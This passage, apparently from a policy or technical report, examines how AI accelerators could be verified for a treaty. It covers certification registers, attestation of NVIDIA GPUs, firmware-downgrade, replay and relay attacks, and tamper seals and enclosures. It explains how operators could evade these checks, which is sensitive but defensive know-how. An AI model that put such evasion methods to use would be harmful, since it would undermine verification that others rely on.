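Some of those releases will repair security flaws. The operator must then choose between installing the patch, which means the device no longer runs the certified version, and keeping the listing along with the flaw. The rules favour keeping the listing. NIST's *FIPS 140 Series Consolidated Validation Certificate* (2025) allows a vendor to label a product as compliant only while the product continues to use the validated version. NIST also treats data encrypted by an unvalidated module as if it were unprotected plaintext. Read literally, these rules mean that an agency's data counts as unencrypted once the agency patches the module, even if the patch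 repairs a dangerous flaw.

Vendors reduce the problem by drawing a small boundary around the module, so that most updates fall outside it and leave the certificate valid, but the certificate then covers less of the chip. Vendors can also use a special route to revalidate a module after repairing a publicly catalogued vulnerability, which Corsec includes among the changes NIST accepts for interim certificates. Revalidation can be quick. Yubico, which makes security keys for logging in to computers, found a flaw in its FIPS-validated keys in March 2019 and had a certificate for the corrected firmware by the end of April. Customers couldn't update their old keys, so Yubico replaced them.

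Buyers can change the incentive too. In 2025 FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies, adopted a policy that lets providers run a patched version of a validated module. This is sensible where the customer trusts the vendor. A treaty partner would be more cautious, because a rule that allows any urgent patch would also allow a malicious one that the vendor labels urgent.

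### Payment terminals

Card payments have the most complete working scheme of this kind, because it continues after the terminal reaches the shop. The card networks founded the PCI Security Standards Council, which writes the security standard for terminals that accept PINs. A vendor submits its terminal to a Council-recognised laboratory, which tests, among other things, whether the terminal erases its keys when opened. If the terminal passes, the Council adds it to a public list with its model name, hardware and firmware versions, approval number and expiry date.

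The version numbers may contain an "x" for details the vendor can change without affecting security, such as the colour of the case, so the laboratory doesn't have to review those changes. When a change does affect security, the laboratory can examine only what differs from the approved version.

Terminal approvals granted under the same version of the standard normally expire together. The Council then moves the terminals to a separate list, and the card networks decide how long merchants may keep using them. The Council can extend the expiry dates, as it did in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted supplies and it gave one generation of terminals an extra year. Since the standard was revised that year, firmware approvals have had their own three-year limit, so a vendor can't rely on one evaluation of its software for the whole life of the hardware.

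The list covers models, and merchants have to look after the individual terminals. The Council's data security standard requires each merchant to:

- keep an up-to-date record of every terminal's make, model, location and serial number
- inspect terminals periodically for signs of tampering or substitution
- train staff to check the identity of anyone who claims to have come to repair a terminal, before letting that person touch it

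The last duty exists because criminals have posed as technicians and swapped terminals in front of the staff. A serial-number record exposes a swap if the replacement has a different number, but it won't expose a terminal altered before delivery. In 2008 investigators found such terminals in European supermarkets. They looked normal from the outside, but the added parts made them roughly 100 grams heavier, so investigators identified them by weight.

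An accelerator scheme could copy most of this, but it could not assume that whoever holds the device will inspect it honestly. A merchant has reason to do so, because it has little to gain from a compromised terminal and may have to pay for the fraud. The operator of a cluster may be the party that wants to cheat. If the operator keeps the register of serial numbers, inspects the servers and admits the technicians, the verifier is relying on records written by the party it is checking. Someone else would have to keep the register and carry out at least some of the inspections.

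Individual accelerators should be much easier to track than payment terminals. Terminals sit on millions of shop counters, many with staff who have never heard of the standard, while 10,000 accelerators may be in one guarded building with a professional maintenance team.

### Certified products that turned out to be weak

Even if the version matches and nobody has tampered with the unit, the evaluators may have missed a flaw. This has happened several times with security chips, which laboratories examine more closely than almost any other product.

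In October 2017 researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and their colleagues disclosed ROCA, a flaw in a software library from the German chip maker Infineon. The library generated keys that were much easier to break than their length suggested. Certified chips, some of them evaluated at EAL5+, had contained the flaw since at least 2012. Infineon replied that Germany's federal information security office had certified the function, and that nobody had found a mathematical weakness during certification.

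TPM-Fail followed in November 2019 and concerned trusted platform modules (TPMs), which store keys and sign attestations for a computer. Daniel Moghimi and colleagues found that attackers could recover signing keys from an STMicroelectronics TPM certified at EAL4+ and from a version that Intel built into its processors' firmware. Intel had been selling processors with the flaw for years, across several generations. The researchers reported it in February 2019, and Intel released its fix nine months later.

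EUCLEAK, a flaw in another Infineon library, went unnoticed the longest. Thomas Roche of the French security firm NinjaLab disclosed it in September 2024. By his count, it had been missed for 14 years and in about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels. It was already present when ROCA was disclosed in 2017, and it went undetected for another seven years despite the extra attention that Infineon's cryptography must have received. The attack requires specialised equipment and physical possession of the device. That is reassuring for someone who carries a security key in a pocket, but much less so for a verifier whose opponent has physical access to the chips.

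None of the three discoveries appears to have led to a wholesale withdrawal of validation certificates. A Common Criteria certificate records that evaluators found no exploitable weakness at the time, which remains true even if someone finds one later. Vendors usually correct the product and have the new version certified, which raises the update dilemma again. When Roche published his work, Infineon had written a corrected library, but to his knowledge it had not yet passed an evaluation.

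Estonia's response to the ROCA vulnerability was more effective than withdrawing the chip's validation certificate, which would have changed nothing on the cards themselves. The affected chips were in about 750,000 national identity cards, and the researchers alerted the government at the end of August 2017. On 3 November the government suspended the digital certificates on the individual cards, and holders could renew them with an update that used a different type of key.

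### What evaluation still achieves

These cases are the failures that became famous, and nobody publishes a matching list of flaws that laboratories caught before release, so they do not show that evaluation is useless. The evidence that exists, including NCC Group's review of Caliptra, is favourable. In the early years of its programme, NIST reported that 48% of the modules submitted for testing had security flaws, which the vendors then corrected. Attackers often have to discover something new to break an evaluated product, while an unevaluated one may contain mistakes that any competent laboratory would have noticed.

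Evaluation also makes it clear who is responsible when a flaw emerges. Each register entry names the vendor, version, laboratory and date, so customers know whom to ask for a fix and which laboratory should explain what it missed. Without a register, a cluster's owner might not even know that its servers contained a flawed component.

A listing is a good reason to rule out common flaws, and a verifier can reasonably require one when buying equipment. But it is poor evidence that a state laboratory couldn't extract a key from the chip. If that possibility matters, the verifier needs an independent check that works even if an adversary has the key.

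### What a list for accelerators would need

The payment scheme and the three flaws point to a list with more detail than NIST's and a much faster way of changing it.

An approved-device list would have to identify individual units as well as evaluated models, with an entry for each accelerator giving its serial number, device certificate and current status. Manufacturers already have much of what this requires. According to NVIDIA, the switch trays that connect its accelerators come with an attestation key in a TPM, and an authority at the manufacturing facility certifies the key for that device. This would let a verifier tell two trays of the same model apart, which no validation certificate can do. But the identity is only as reliable as the TPM that holds the key, and TPM-Fail was a flaw in this kind of component. The list also would not establish where a unit is, and approval of destinations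 and sites is a separate process.

The list should include firmware hashes, as S.A.F.E. reports do, so that a computer can check 10,000 accelerators in moments. Each hash would need its own status and end date. When a vendor releases a security patch, the scheme could provisionally approve the new hash after a short review of the changes and give operators, say, 30 days to stop using the old one. Operators could then patch without losing their listing. The short review is the weak point, and rival states would probably insist that their own experts take part.

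Revocation has to work at several scales. If a thief extracts one chip's key, the scheme should be able to revoke that chip alone. A firmware flaw calls for revoking one firmware hash, and a flaw in the silicon may affect the whole model. Someone also has to identify the affected products quickly. sec-certs tries to do this by automatically linking existing certificates to known vulnerabilities, but it warns that nobody has reviewed the links and some will be wrong. A scheme for accelerators could avoid this guesswork by requiring vendors to declare which security components each model contains.

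Verifiers would also have to fetch the revocation list themselves. An operator that supplies its own copy could simply supply last month's.

How quickly officials revoke a flawed device's approval will depend on whether a fix or replacement is available. Estonia took about two months even though it had an update for its cards. If a flaw lies in an accelerator's permanent circuits, no update will remove it, and immediate revocation could shut down clusters worth billions of dollars. Officials would be under great pressure to ignore the flaw. It would help to agree in advance on a status between approved and revoked, under which the affected chips keep running until a fixed date but inspectors visit more often and stop accepting the chips' signatures as evidence.

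## How does a chip prove its identity and firmware remotely?

An approved-device list is useful only if the verifier can tell which entry a particular chip matches. In attestation, the chip identifies itself by signing a report with a key that the operator should be unable to read.

### From the factory to a signed report

The manufacturer either writes a secret key into the chip or has the chip generate one. The second method is safer because no copy of the key exists outside the chip. The manufacturer then signs a device certificate, a digital document that ties the matching public key to that one chip.

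A company that makes millions of chips doesn't want to use its most valuable signing key, the root key, on every chip, so it uses a chain of certificates. The root key signs a certificate for a second key, which signs one for a third, and so on down to the chip. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2025 security analysis of NVIDIA's GPUs, describes a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies two, and the driver, the software a server uses to control its GPU, supplies the other three. The operator could tamper with the driver, but a forged certificate would fail because the verifier keeps its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate and checks each certificate's signature with the key in the certificate above it.

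When the chip starts, it records its firmware. Start-up happens in stages, and each stage hashes the next one before running it. A TPM, for example, combines each new hash *m* with the value already in a register:

*R*(new) = hash(*R*(old) followed by *m*)

Software can extend the register in this way, but it can't set the register to a value of its choice or undo an earlier entry without a restart. The second stage records the third stage's hash before running it, so a malicious third stage can't remove that entry. Secure boot blocks firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed. The manufacturer may have signed dozens of versions over the years, and measurement shows which one the chip loaded.

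Some chips also tie their keys to these measurements. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), an NVIDIA Hopper GPU derives its attestation key from measurements each time it starts and signs the public half with its permanent device key. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes something similar in BlueField-3, a processor that handles a server's network traffic. One of the processor's certificates contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first firmware that an update can change, and another contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards.

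The verifier can now challenge the chip by sending a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The chip puts the nonce and its measurements into a report and signs it. The verifier then checks that:

1. the certificates lead from the signing key to the manufacturer's root
2. the manufacturer has not revoked any of them
3. the signature is valid and the report contains the right nonce
4. the measurements match the reference measurements that the manufacturer has published for approved firmware

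The revocation check needs its own nonce, because otherwise an operator who controls the network could answer the query with a reply from before the revocation. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists the results of all these checks, includes a test for this. It also reports whether secure boot is on and whether the chip's debug facilities are off. An open debug port might let someone read or change a running chip without affecting its measurements.

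A failed check must also have a consequence. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM standard, points out that attestation does nothing for security if nobody reads the logged results. A cloud customer can refuse to send its data to a machine that fails. A treaty would need an equivalent response, such as an inspection within a few days.

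### A pass, old firmware and a replay

Intel (2026), which runs a verification service, gives a sample result in which two Blackwell GPUs pass. Both reports contain the verifier's nonce. Each GPU has its own identity number, and both run driver 590.48.01 and the same version of the vBIOS, the firmware stored with the GPU. The signatures are valid, the debug facilities are off and the measurements match the reference measurements. The certificates on the reference measurements expire in late 2027, while those behind the signed reports run until 31 December 9999 and so can in practice be ended only by revocation.

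Suppose the second GPU instead runs year-old firmware with a known security flaw. It could still pass all four checks, because NVIDIA's software looks up the reference measurements for whichever firmware version the GPU reports. Genuine old firmware matches the measurements for its version.

A dishonest operator can therefore load an old version that NVIDIA signed, exploit its flaw once the chip is running, and take control of the firmware. The measurement still looks correct because the chip took it before the attack.

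The verifier therefore needs its own rule about versions. NVIDIA's *Configuring attestation* explains how to write one, but its example policy requires only that every device be a GPU with matching measurements, so it would accept the old version. Old firmware fails automatically only if NVIDIA has no reference for it, or if the reference's certificate has expired or NVIDIA has revoked it. If the certificate has expired, NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells the user to update. For a treaty, it would be safer to compare each chip with a list like the one in section 3, which gives every firmware hash an end date.

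In the third case, the operator has saved a good answer from March and has since installed altered firmware. The verifier sends a new challenge in June, and the operator returns the March answer. The signature is valid because the chip did sign that answer, and the certificates and measurements are fine too. But the answer contains the March nonce, so the verifier rejects it. The operator can't substitute the June nonce without invalidating the signature. Even with a billion saved answers, the chance that one contains the new 256-bit nonce is about 1 in 10^68.

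A nonce protects against replayed answers only if the verifier chooses it. According to NVIDIA, one of the commands for requesting measurements from the switch trays in its racks makes the nonce optional, and the tray's management controller generates one if the request omits it. A verifier who accepts that default can't tell whether the answer is new.

### NVIDIA's service and the chips it covers

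NVIDIA publishes its reference measurements in signed files called reference integrity manifests, with separate files for driver and vBIOS versions. Customers can compare a GPU's report with these files themselves or send the report to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service. The service checks the report in the cloud and returns a signed result that other software can verify.

According to NVIDIA's release notes, the service began supporting the H100 in July 2023. It added early access for the switches that connect GPUs in August 2024 and support for Blackwell in January 2025. NVIDIA's current software collects this evidence only from Hopper and later generations, which excludes the A100, the company's previous flagship for data centres.

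Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA's free monitoring service, can attest even fewer chips. It can attest Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin GPUs every day, but it only monitors the health of Hopper GPUs. Owners of H100s, the Hopper GPUs with the FIPS certificate, therefore have to use the remote attestation service directly or run the checks themselves. Section 7 discusses the possible role of Fleet Intelligence in export control.

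Attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs grew out of confidential computing, a set of hardware features that isolate a workload from the machine's operator and provide evidence of that isolation. This origin helps explain what the GPU's report covers. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user who had modified part of the driver was surprised that the GPU still passed attestation. A reply explained that the GPU measures the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but not the driver itself, which runs on the server's main processor.

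The main processor has to attest to its own software. Intel recommends checking two reports together, one from an isolated virtual machine on an Intel processor and one from the GPU. It does not consider the GPU's report alone a complete solution.

Attestation can also fail for innocent reasons. Some Hopper GPUs develop faults in their high-bandwidth memory, which NVIDIA can repair by permanently switching off the faulty channels. The repair changes the measurements in a way that older drivers did not recognise, so repaired GPUs failed attestation as if someone had altered them. In its advisory, NVIDIA recommends a newer driver and says that the failures are not a security vulnerability. An operator who had tampered with a GPU could falsely claim that NVIDIA had repaired it, so a verifier who suspects the operator would need a repair record from someone else.

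### Why a rack is harder than a GPU

A rack has many more components that need to attest. NVIDIA's *Network Logical Architecture* describes a rack with 72 GPUs in 18 trays. Each tray also has four network cards and a data-processing unit (a chip like BlueField-3). With the 36 general-purpose processors, that makes 198 components before counting switches. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs needs about 140 racks, so it would have nearly 28,000 such components.

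A switch tray in NVIDIA's GB200 system adds five components that each have their own root of trust for signing measurements: the management controller, a programmable chip, the processor's start-up firmware and two switch chips. A TPM also on the tray covers the software that starts the operating system, but the verifier has to reach the TPM through a separate network connection. The management controller can collect the signed measurements from all five components, including its own. It can't forge the other components' signatures, but it could withhold their measurements.

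Even if every answer is valid, the verifier doesn't know whether the components are in the same rack. Suppose an operator secretly moves 32 of a rack's 72 GPUs to another building. When the verifier sends its challenges, the operator forwards 32 of them to the missing GPUs, which sign the new nonces correctly, so the verifier receives 72 valid answers. This is a relay attack, which *PRA-TLS* (2026) defines as the use of valid evidence from another machine. Nonces don't prevent it, because they only show that the answers are new.

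The defence is to bind the components' responses together. *PRA-TLS* does this on a single machine by encrypting the nonce with a key that only the security hardware on that machine can derive. If the operator relays the request to another machine, that machine derives a different key and decryption fails.

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes another method, in which isolated software on an Intel processor collects the GPUs' report and includes it in the processor's signed report. The operator can't swap the GPU report afterwards without invalidating the processor's signature. The verifier still has to trust that the isolated software collected the report from a GPU in the same machine.

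NVIDIA's list of results has an optional field that identifies each GPU's physical links to switches. A verifier could compare these with the links it expects in that rack.

None of this is yet a settled method for a whole rack. In the summary of a June 2026 conference talk, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) listed binding separate components together to prevent relay and substitution among the challenges they had faced.

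Reference measurements can't identify individual components, because they have to fit every unit of a model. NVIDIA leaves serial numbers out of them and tells verifiers to ignore any measurement that has no reference value. The verifier must instead get each component's identity from its certificate and keep its own record of which components belong in which rack. An inspector could make that record when the rack is assembled, but someone would have to update it whenever a technician replaces a part.

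The number of components also makes false alarms a serious problem. If each of the 198 components wrongly fails one check in a thousand, a rack has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm per round of checks, and the cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have about 28 per round. Updates can cause some of these false alarms because the two switch chips on a tray may briefly run different firmware versions. The Trusted Computing Group warns that one bad signal can cause hardware worth millions to be wrongly rejected, and that large AI machines have almost no spare capacity. If checks run daily, operators who see 28 false alarms a day will soon start to ignore them and could easily miss a real alarm.

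### What a pass leaves open

A pass means that a genuine chip started with approved firmware and that the operator could reach it when the challenge arrived. As section 1 describes, someone may still have opened the chip or soldered a device to the board without changing the measurements, and the operator may have other accelerators that never receive a challenge.

The GPU's report doesn't identify the workload either. The main processor can add a hash of the software in its isolated virtual machine, but the hash is useful only if the verifier knows what that software does. The Trusted Computing Group makes the same point about software hashes in general, which become meaningful once the software has been audited or its code published. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's attestation also doesn't establish a machine's physical location.

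Remote attestation assumes that the chip's keys are still secret. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes physical attacks, published in 2025, that undermined attestation in commercial confidential computing. Intel and AMD treat such attacks as outside the threat model of their current products and expect data centres to control physical access. *TEE Anchor* accepts that well-guarded data centres are harder to attack. Relying on physical security is reasonable for a cloud customer who trusts the data centre's operator, but a treaty partner may suspect that operator. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) argues that the threat model should include physical access, partly because attestation reports don't identify the cloud provider whose data centre holds the chip.

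### Relying on the manufacturer

NVIDIA signs the device certificates, firmware and reference measurements, and runs the revocation service and remote verifier. It could therefore create a false pass by certifying a key that isn't in any chip, by approving malicious firmware and publishing a matching reference, or by signing a false result. A government might compel it to do so, or someone who stole the right signing key might do it without NVIDIA's knowledge (see section 8).

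NVIDIA's documentation labels verification through its own cloud service "Most Secure". That is reasonable advice for an ordinary customer, who has to trust NVIDIA's chip anyway. The service runs in an isolated environment that can itself be checked by attestation, which should protect it from hackers and the cloud company's staff, but it doesn't protect customers from NVIDIA. NVIDIA also collects the GPUs' unique identities and users' IP addresses, so a foreign government that used the service for all its clusters would give an American company a detailed register of its AI chips.

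An independent verifier removes only part of the dependence on NVIDIA. Intel's service normally forwards the GPU's report to NVIDIA and passes on the response, so it can't return a combined result when NVIDIA's service is down. Intel's service can instead check the report with a locally deployed component, but that component still gets its reference measurements and revocation status from NVIDIA.

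A verifier could also save every reference file that NVIDIA publishes and compare its copies with those of other verifiers. That would make it hard for NVIDIA to secretly give one country a special reference file for malicious firmware. The Trusted Computing Group recommends something similar for software, a public log that nobody can change without detection. It acknowledges that the log doesn't guarantee that anyone has inspected the software in it.

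Another option is to give the chip a second certificate from someone other than its manufacturer. NVIDIA lets customers add their own certificate chains to its ConnectX-9 network cards. An inspection body could use this to certify each card after examining it, and could then recognise the card without relying on NVIDIA's certificates. The roots of trust on the GB200 switch trays do not support adding certificate chains in this way.

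*Unprivileged Topology Certificates* proposes identifying a GPU by small differences in its memory timing, without a manufacturer's key. In principle, an inspector could record this fingerprint on the first visit and check it on later ones. However, the fingerprint would not show which firmware the GPU is running, and the method is much newer than cryptographic attestation and has no comparable record of use.

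With all of these measures, the verifier must still trust the circuits that hold the keys and take the measurements. Open designs such as Caliptra reduce the need for trust only if the verifier can confirm that the manufacturer built the published design. Baker and colleagues call for thoroughly vetted open designs for secure boot, confidential computing and tamper protection, and for a way to scan a finished chip and check that its layout matches the design, but they list both as unsolved research problems.

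How much this matters depends on who is checking whom. An American verifier has little reason to think NVIDIA would falsify reports to help a Chinese operator. A Chinese verifier checking an American cluster has to consider that NVIDIA and the operator answer to the same government. If the operator designs its own accelerators, as Google and Amazon do, the same company may make the chip, sign its certificate and run the data centre, so a signed report from the chip gives an outsider little more assurance than the company's word.

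## How can tampering with chips and servers be made visible?

A chip can pass every remote check in section 4 even after someone has opened its server and soldered a probe to the board. Detecting that kind of interference takes physical evidence. Johnston (2006), in *Tamper-Indicating Seals*, distinguishes locks, which delay an intruder, from alarms, which bring guards while he is still there, and seals, which leave evidence to be found later. Many seals break easily, but they work only if they are hard to repair.

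### Numbered seals

The simplest seal is a strap, wire loop or sticker with a serial number, fixed across a joint so that opening the joint breaks the seal. On an AI server, it would go across the lid or across the latch that holds a tray in the rack. The racks described in section 4 hold four GPUs per tray, so a cluster of 10,000 GPUs has about 2,500 trays to seal. The inspector checks that each seal is present and undamaged, and that its number matches the one recorded on the previous visit.

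An intruder can try to open and reclose the seal without leaving a mark, repair the damage, or replace it with a counterfeit that has the same number. An intruder can also avoid the seal by going in through another panel.

Most of the public evidence on how well seals resist tampering comes from one group, the Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. An early study, *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, examined 79 unpowered seals, some of them in use or under consideration for nuclear security. The team learned to spoof every one with quick, low-tech methods. *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* (Johnston and Garcia) reported on 94 seals and their use in protecting computers. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) covered another 198 seals and demonstrated 289 attacks, at least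 one for each seal. All the seals could be defeated quickly with methods available to almost anyone. Expensive electronic seals were no harder to defeat than many cheap mechanical ones. According to an article from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the most expensive seal in its tests cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest. *Defeating Existing Tamper-Indicating Seals*, from Argonne National Laboratory, gives a later tally of 244 seals, about 19% of which had a role in nuclear safeguards.

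These results are bad, but they are old, and the counts probably overlap. The attackers had practised, and they worked without a guard or camera nearby. A comparably broad public test of current seals is hard to find, so nobody can say with much confidence how much the seals have improved.

Inspectors are a weakness too. At a conference on seals, Johnston's group asked 72 tamper-detection experts to pick out the food and drug packages that an undergraduate had tampered with, and the experts did no better than guessing. In another experiment, volunteers judged whether impressions in clay were genuine or counterfeit. They were wrong nearly a third of the time, and they called too many impressions fake even though they knew fakes were a small minority. Consumer packaging and clay are much cruder than a good security seal, so these error rates don't apply directly to a trained inspector in a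 data centre. But Johnston adds that modern seal inspectors rarely get a genuine seal to compare with the one they are checking, which would be easy to fix.

False alarms cost money as well. If technicians accidentally damage 1% of the cluster's seals in a year, 25 trays will have broken seals that nobody can explain. Someone then has to take each tray out of service and look for changes inside.

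Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco found that simple changes to a seal, or to how people use it, could often make it far more effective, but that users almost never made them. A conventional seal has to preserve evidence of tampering until the next inspection, which gives the intruder time to remove the evidence or replace the whole seal. In *New Tamper-Indicating Seals*, Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2006) argue for "anti-evidence" seals instead. The verifier stores a secret in the seal when closing it, and opening the seal erases the secret at once. The intruder can't hide the opening afterwards, because he would have to restore a secret he has never seen.

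### Photographed surface patterns

Anyone can read a serial number and print it on a forgery. A random physical pattern is much harder to reproduce, because even the manufacturer can't make the same one twice.

Some fibre-optic seals use a bundle of fibres looped through the latch. The inspector photographs the end of the bundle when closing the seal and again on the next visit, and the two pictures differ if somebody has cut or replaced the bundle. The International Atomic Energy Agency has long used metal cap seals with random marks on their inner surfaces. Staff photograph the marks before issuing each seal, and inspectors return removed seals to headquarters for comparison. A cheap version for a server would be glitter varnish over the screw heads, which security-conscious travellers already use on laptops.

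Software usually compares the photographs and gives a similarity score, so someone has to set the score that counts as a match. Dust, scratches and a slightly different camera angle lower the score of an untouched seal. If the threshold is strict, inspectors waste time checking seals that are only dirty, and if it is lenient, they may accept a good forgery. Nobody seems to have published rates of false alarms and missed forgeries for patterns on data-centre servers, where warm air and vibration would make matching harder.

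The pattern also reveals tampering only at the joint it covers. The verifier must keep the reference photographs, because an operator who could replace them wouldn't need to copy the pattern.

### Cameras

Cameras record the space around the hardware, so they can reveal an intruder even when the tampering leaves no mark. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that data centres typically already have round-the-clock video, and that the methods used to monitor nuclear material would be fairly simple to adapt.

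But the existing cameras belong to the operator. A verifier who suspects the operator needs separate cameras that have sealed housings and sign their images, so that nobody can substitute an old recording. The inspector then checks the housings and signatures, looks for gaps in the footage, and compares every server opening with the maintenance log.

A camera can show that a technician had a tray open for 20 minutes, but probably not what the technician did inside it. False alarms are also a bigger problem in a large cluster, where people open equipment all the time, than in a nuclear store, where they seldom touch the material. Section 8 discusses how to tell routine work from tampering. Even a ten-minute camera failure casts doubt on every rack in view, so important racks need overlapping coverage.

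Cameras may still matter more than the choice of seal. Petrie and Aarne accept that intruders can break some older seals, but think it would be difficult to do so across a large share of a data centre without anyone noticing. The seals alone don't support that claim, because if a practised person needs five minutes per seal, 100 seals take a little over eight hours. The operation is hard to hide because someone has to spend a working day opening servers in front of cameras and colleagues.

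### Casings with sensors

The usual sensor in a server casing is a switch under the lid, which detects someone lifting the lid but not someone drilling through the side.

*Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) describes a way to monitor the whole interior of a casing. A small transmitter inside sends out radio waves, which reflect off the parts before reaching a receiver. The received signal depends on how the parts are arranged, so the monitor raises an alarm if a new measurement differs too much from the stored reference. An inspector would check the signed alarm log without needing to open the casing.

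According to Petrie and Aarne, tests of this prototype have used only metal probes, so it is unclear how well it detects plastic or glass tools. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) identifies a more serious gap in the original design, which assumed that an attacker couldn't predict how an intrusion would change the signal. A determined attacker might practise on a copy of the server, or manipulate the signal that the receiver measures. The radio waves also have to reach every part of the interior, which is hard to arrange in a computer not designed for it. The 2025 design adds a panel of switchable reflectors that changes the radio environment on command, making the correct signal harder to predict.

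Such a sensor is hard to use in a server because the fans move and the temperature changes with the workload. The alarm threshold has to allow for both, so tampering that disturbs the sensor no more than they do can go undetected.

### Conductive meshes

A dense mesh of fine conductors around the protected parts replaces the single switch. A circuit continuously measures the mesh's electrical resistance or capacitance (its ability to store charge). Drilling through the mesh breaks or short-circuits a conductor and changes the measurement. Designers add sensors for temperature, radiation, laser light and abnormal voltage, because an intruder may try to disable the circuit before cutting the mesh. A battery keeps the circuit and sensors running when the power is off.

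This technology is mainly tamper-responsive, meaning that the circuit erases the keys within milliseconds of detecting tampering. The device can then no longer sign, which a remote verifier can detect. Petrie and Aarne suggest that every accelerator regularly send an "all OK" signal, and that someone investigate any accelerator that misses one.

Meshes have a better public record than seals. The IBM security modules mentioned in section 2 use meshes, and Petrie and Aarne know of no public break of the current models or of a comparable product from the firm Private Machines. Researchers did extract keys from an older IBM module, but they did so by abusing its software commands, without breaching the enclosure. The vendors publish little about how their defences work, so the absence of a known break is weaker evidence of security than it would be for an open design.

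A common mistake is to protect only part of a device against tampering. In 2008 Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson at Cambridge examined two certified payment terminals with tamper protection around their most sensitive parts. The line that carried data from the customer's card ran outside the protected area, and they tapped it with a paperclip in one terminal and a needle in the other.

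As in section 4, rare false alarms add up across a cluster. If each of 10,000 accelerators has one false alarm every 100 years, 100 of them will erase their keys every year. An authorised person then has to inspect each one and give it new keys. If the tamper response destroys the accelerator instead, and a replacement costs $30,000, the false alarms cost $3 million a year.

### Enclosures that generate their own key

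A battery adds weight, eventually runs down and complicates shipping. An enclosure doesn't need a battery if its key comes from its own physical structure. This kind of enclosure uses a physical unclonable function (PUF), a component whose tiny manufacturing differences give it measurements that nobody can reproduce in another copy.

Suppose the enclosure contains a mesh with several hundred crossing points, each with a slightly different capacitance. At start-up, a circuit measures them all and converts the results into bits. The measurements vary slightly each time, so an error-correcting code removes the differences to produce the same key. The key decrypts the device's firmware or its signing key. If someone has drilled through the mesh, too many values have changed for the code to correct, the calculation gives the wrong key, and the device can't start or sign. The key doesn't exist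 while the power is off, so an intruder can't read it then.

A valid signature is evidence that the enclosure was intact when the device started, so the verifier doesn't need to look at the enclosure. O'Gara and colleagues want research into such enclosures for AI hardware because the enclosures protect a device while it is switched off, and the device can keep probing them after start-up to detect later attacks.

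The error-correcting code has to tolerate temperature changes and ageing without correcting the damage from a fine drill. If it tolerates too little, an untampered device fails to start, and if it tolerates too much, an attacker can drill a small hole without losing the key. *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025) studies this trade-off mathematically and cites more than a decade of work on such keys, including a battery-free envelope called B-TREPID. This research covers small security devices, which don't have to shed a kilowatt of heat.

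Petrie and Aarne raise two further problems. Reading the mesh may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks on a running device, so the device also needs active sensors. Once the device has derived the key, the key also has to pass through ordinary wires and registers, where a laboratory might read it. The best defence is a layout in which nobody can reach those wires without first destroying the mesh.

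### The flexHEG enclosure

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) are a proposal to combine such an enclosure with a guarantee processor, an auxiliary chip that checks how an accelerator is used. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the reports that set out the proposal.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic version, in which the enclosure surrounds one AI chip, all its memory and other components, and the guarantee processor. Data leaves only in encrypted form. If the sensors detect an intrusion, a circuit erases the secrets on both chips, including the private key for signing reports. The AI chip might still compute after that, but it could no longer produce a report that anyone would accept. The design keeps this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger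 it remotely. Otherwise, whoever controlled the firmware updates could shut down a rival's clusters.

The circuit could also permanently disable the accelerator. One method charges capacitors during normal operation and discharges them into the chip at a damaging voltage. This would work on existing accelerators, whereas the microscopic fuses mentioned in section 1 have to be designed into the chip. Speakers at BSides Las Vegas (2025), a security conference, reported a demonstration in which a tamper response physically destroyed a GPU. The sensors must still detect the intruder in time, which is harder than destroying the chip.

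The enclosure could instead surround a circuit board, a tray, a whole rack or the building. Petrie and Aarne expect larger enclosures to be quicker to develop because they needn't fit each model of accelerator so closely. But one breach of a larger enclosure exposes more chips, and something inside will eventually need repair.

Cankaya and colleagues cite 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 H100s. According to Petrie and Aarne, Meta confirmed hardware problems as the cause of 78% of them. At that rate, a sealed rack of 72 accelerators would have about ten hardware problems a year. A restart would clear some of them, but the rest would require spare accelerators inside the rack. Including spares is feasible where a central switch connects all the accelerators, but harder in Google's grid-like layouts, where one failed chip disrupts the routing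 around it.

A tamper-evident enclosure has to let out the chip's heat, which is up to 1,200 watts for an NVIDIA B200. If the enclosure's wall runs between the chip and its cooler, the wall must be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. If the cooler is inside the enclosure, air or liquid has to pass through the wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest a metal foam that lets air in but gives no straight path for a tool, with radio sensing to detect changes in the foam. For liquid cooling, a sealed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside, so no pipe has to cross the wall.

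**Power and cabling.** Cables do have to cross it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists cooling and high-bandwidth connections together as unsolved difficulties, because both need a bridge between the inside and the outside. The data in the cables also needs encryption, and the cost depends on which cables cross the boundary. Petrie and Aarne give rough figures for an H100:

| Traffic to encrypt | Data rate | Approximate share of the chip's computing power |
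|---|---|---|
| Connection towards the wider network (PCIe) | 128 GB/s | 0.5% |
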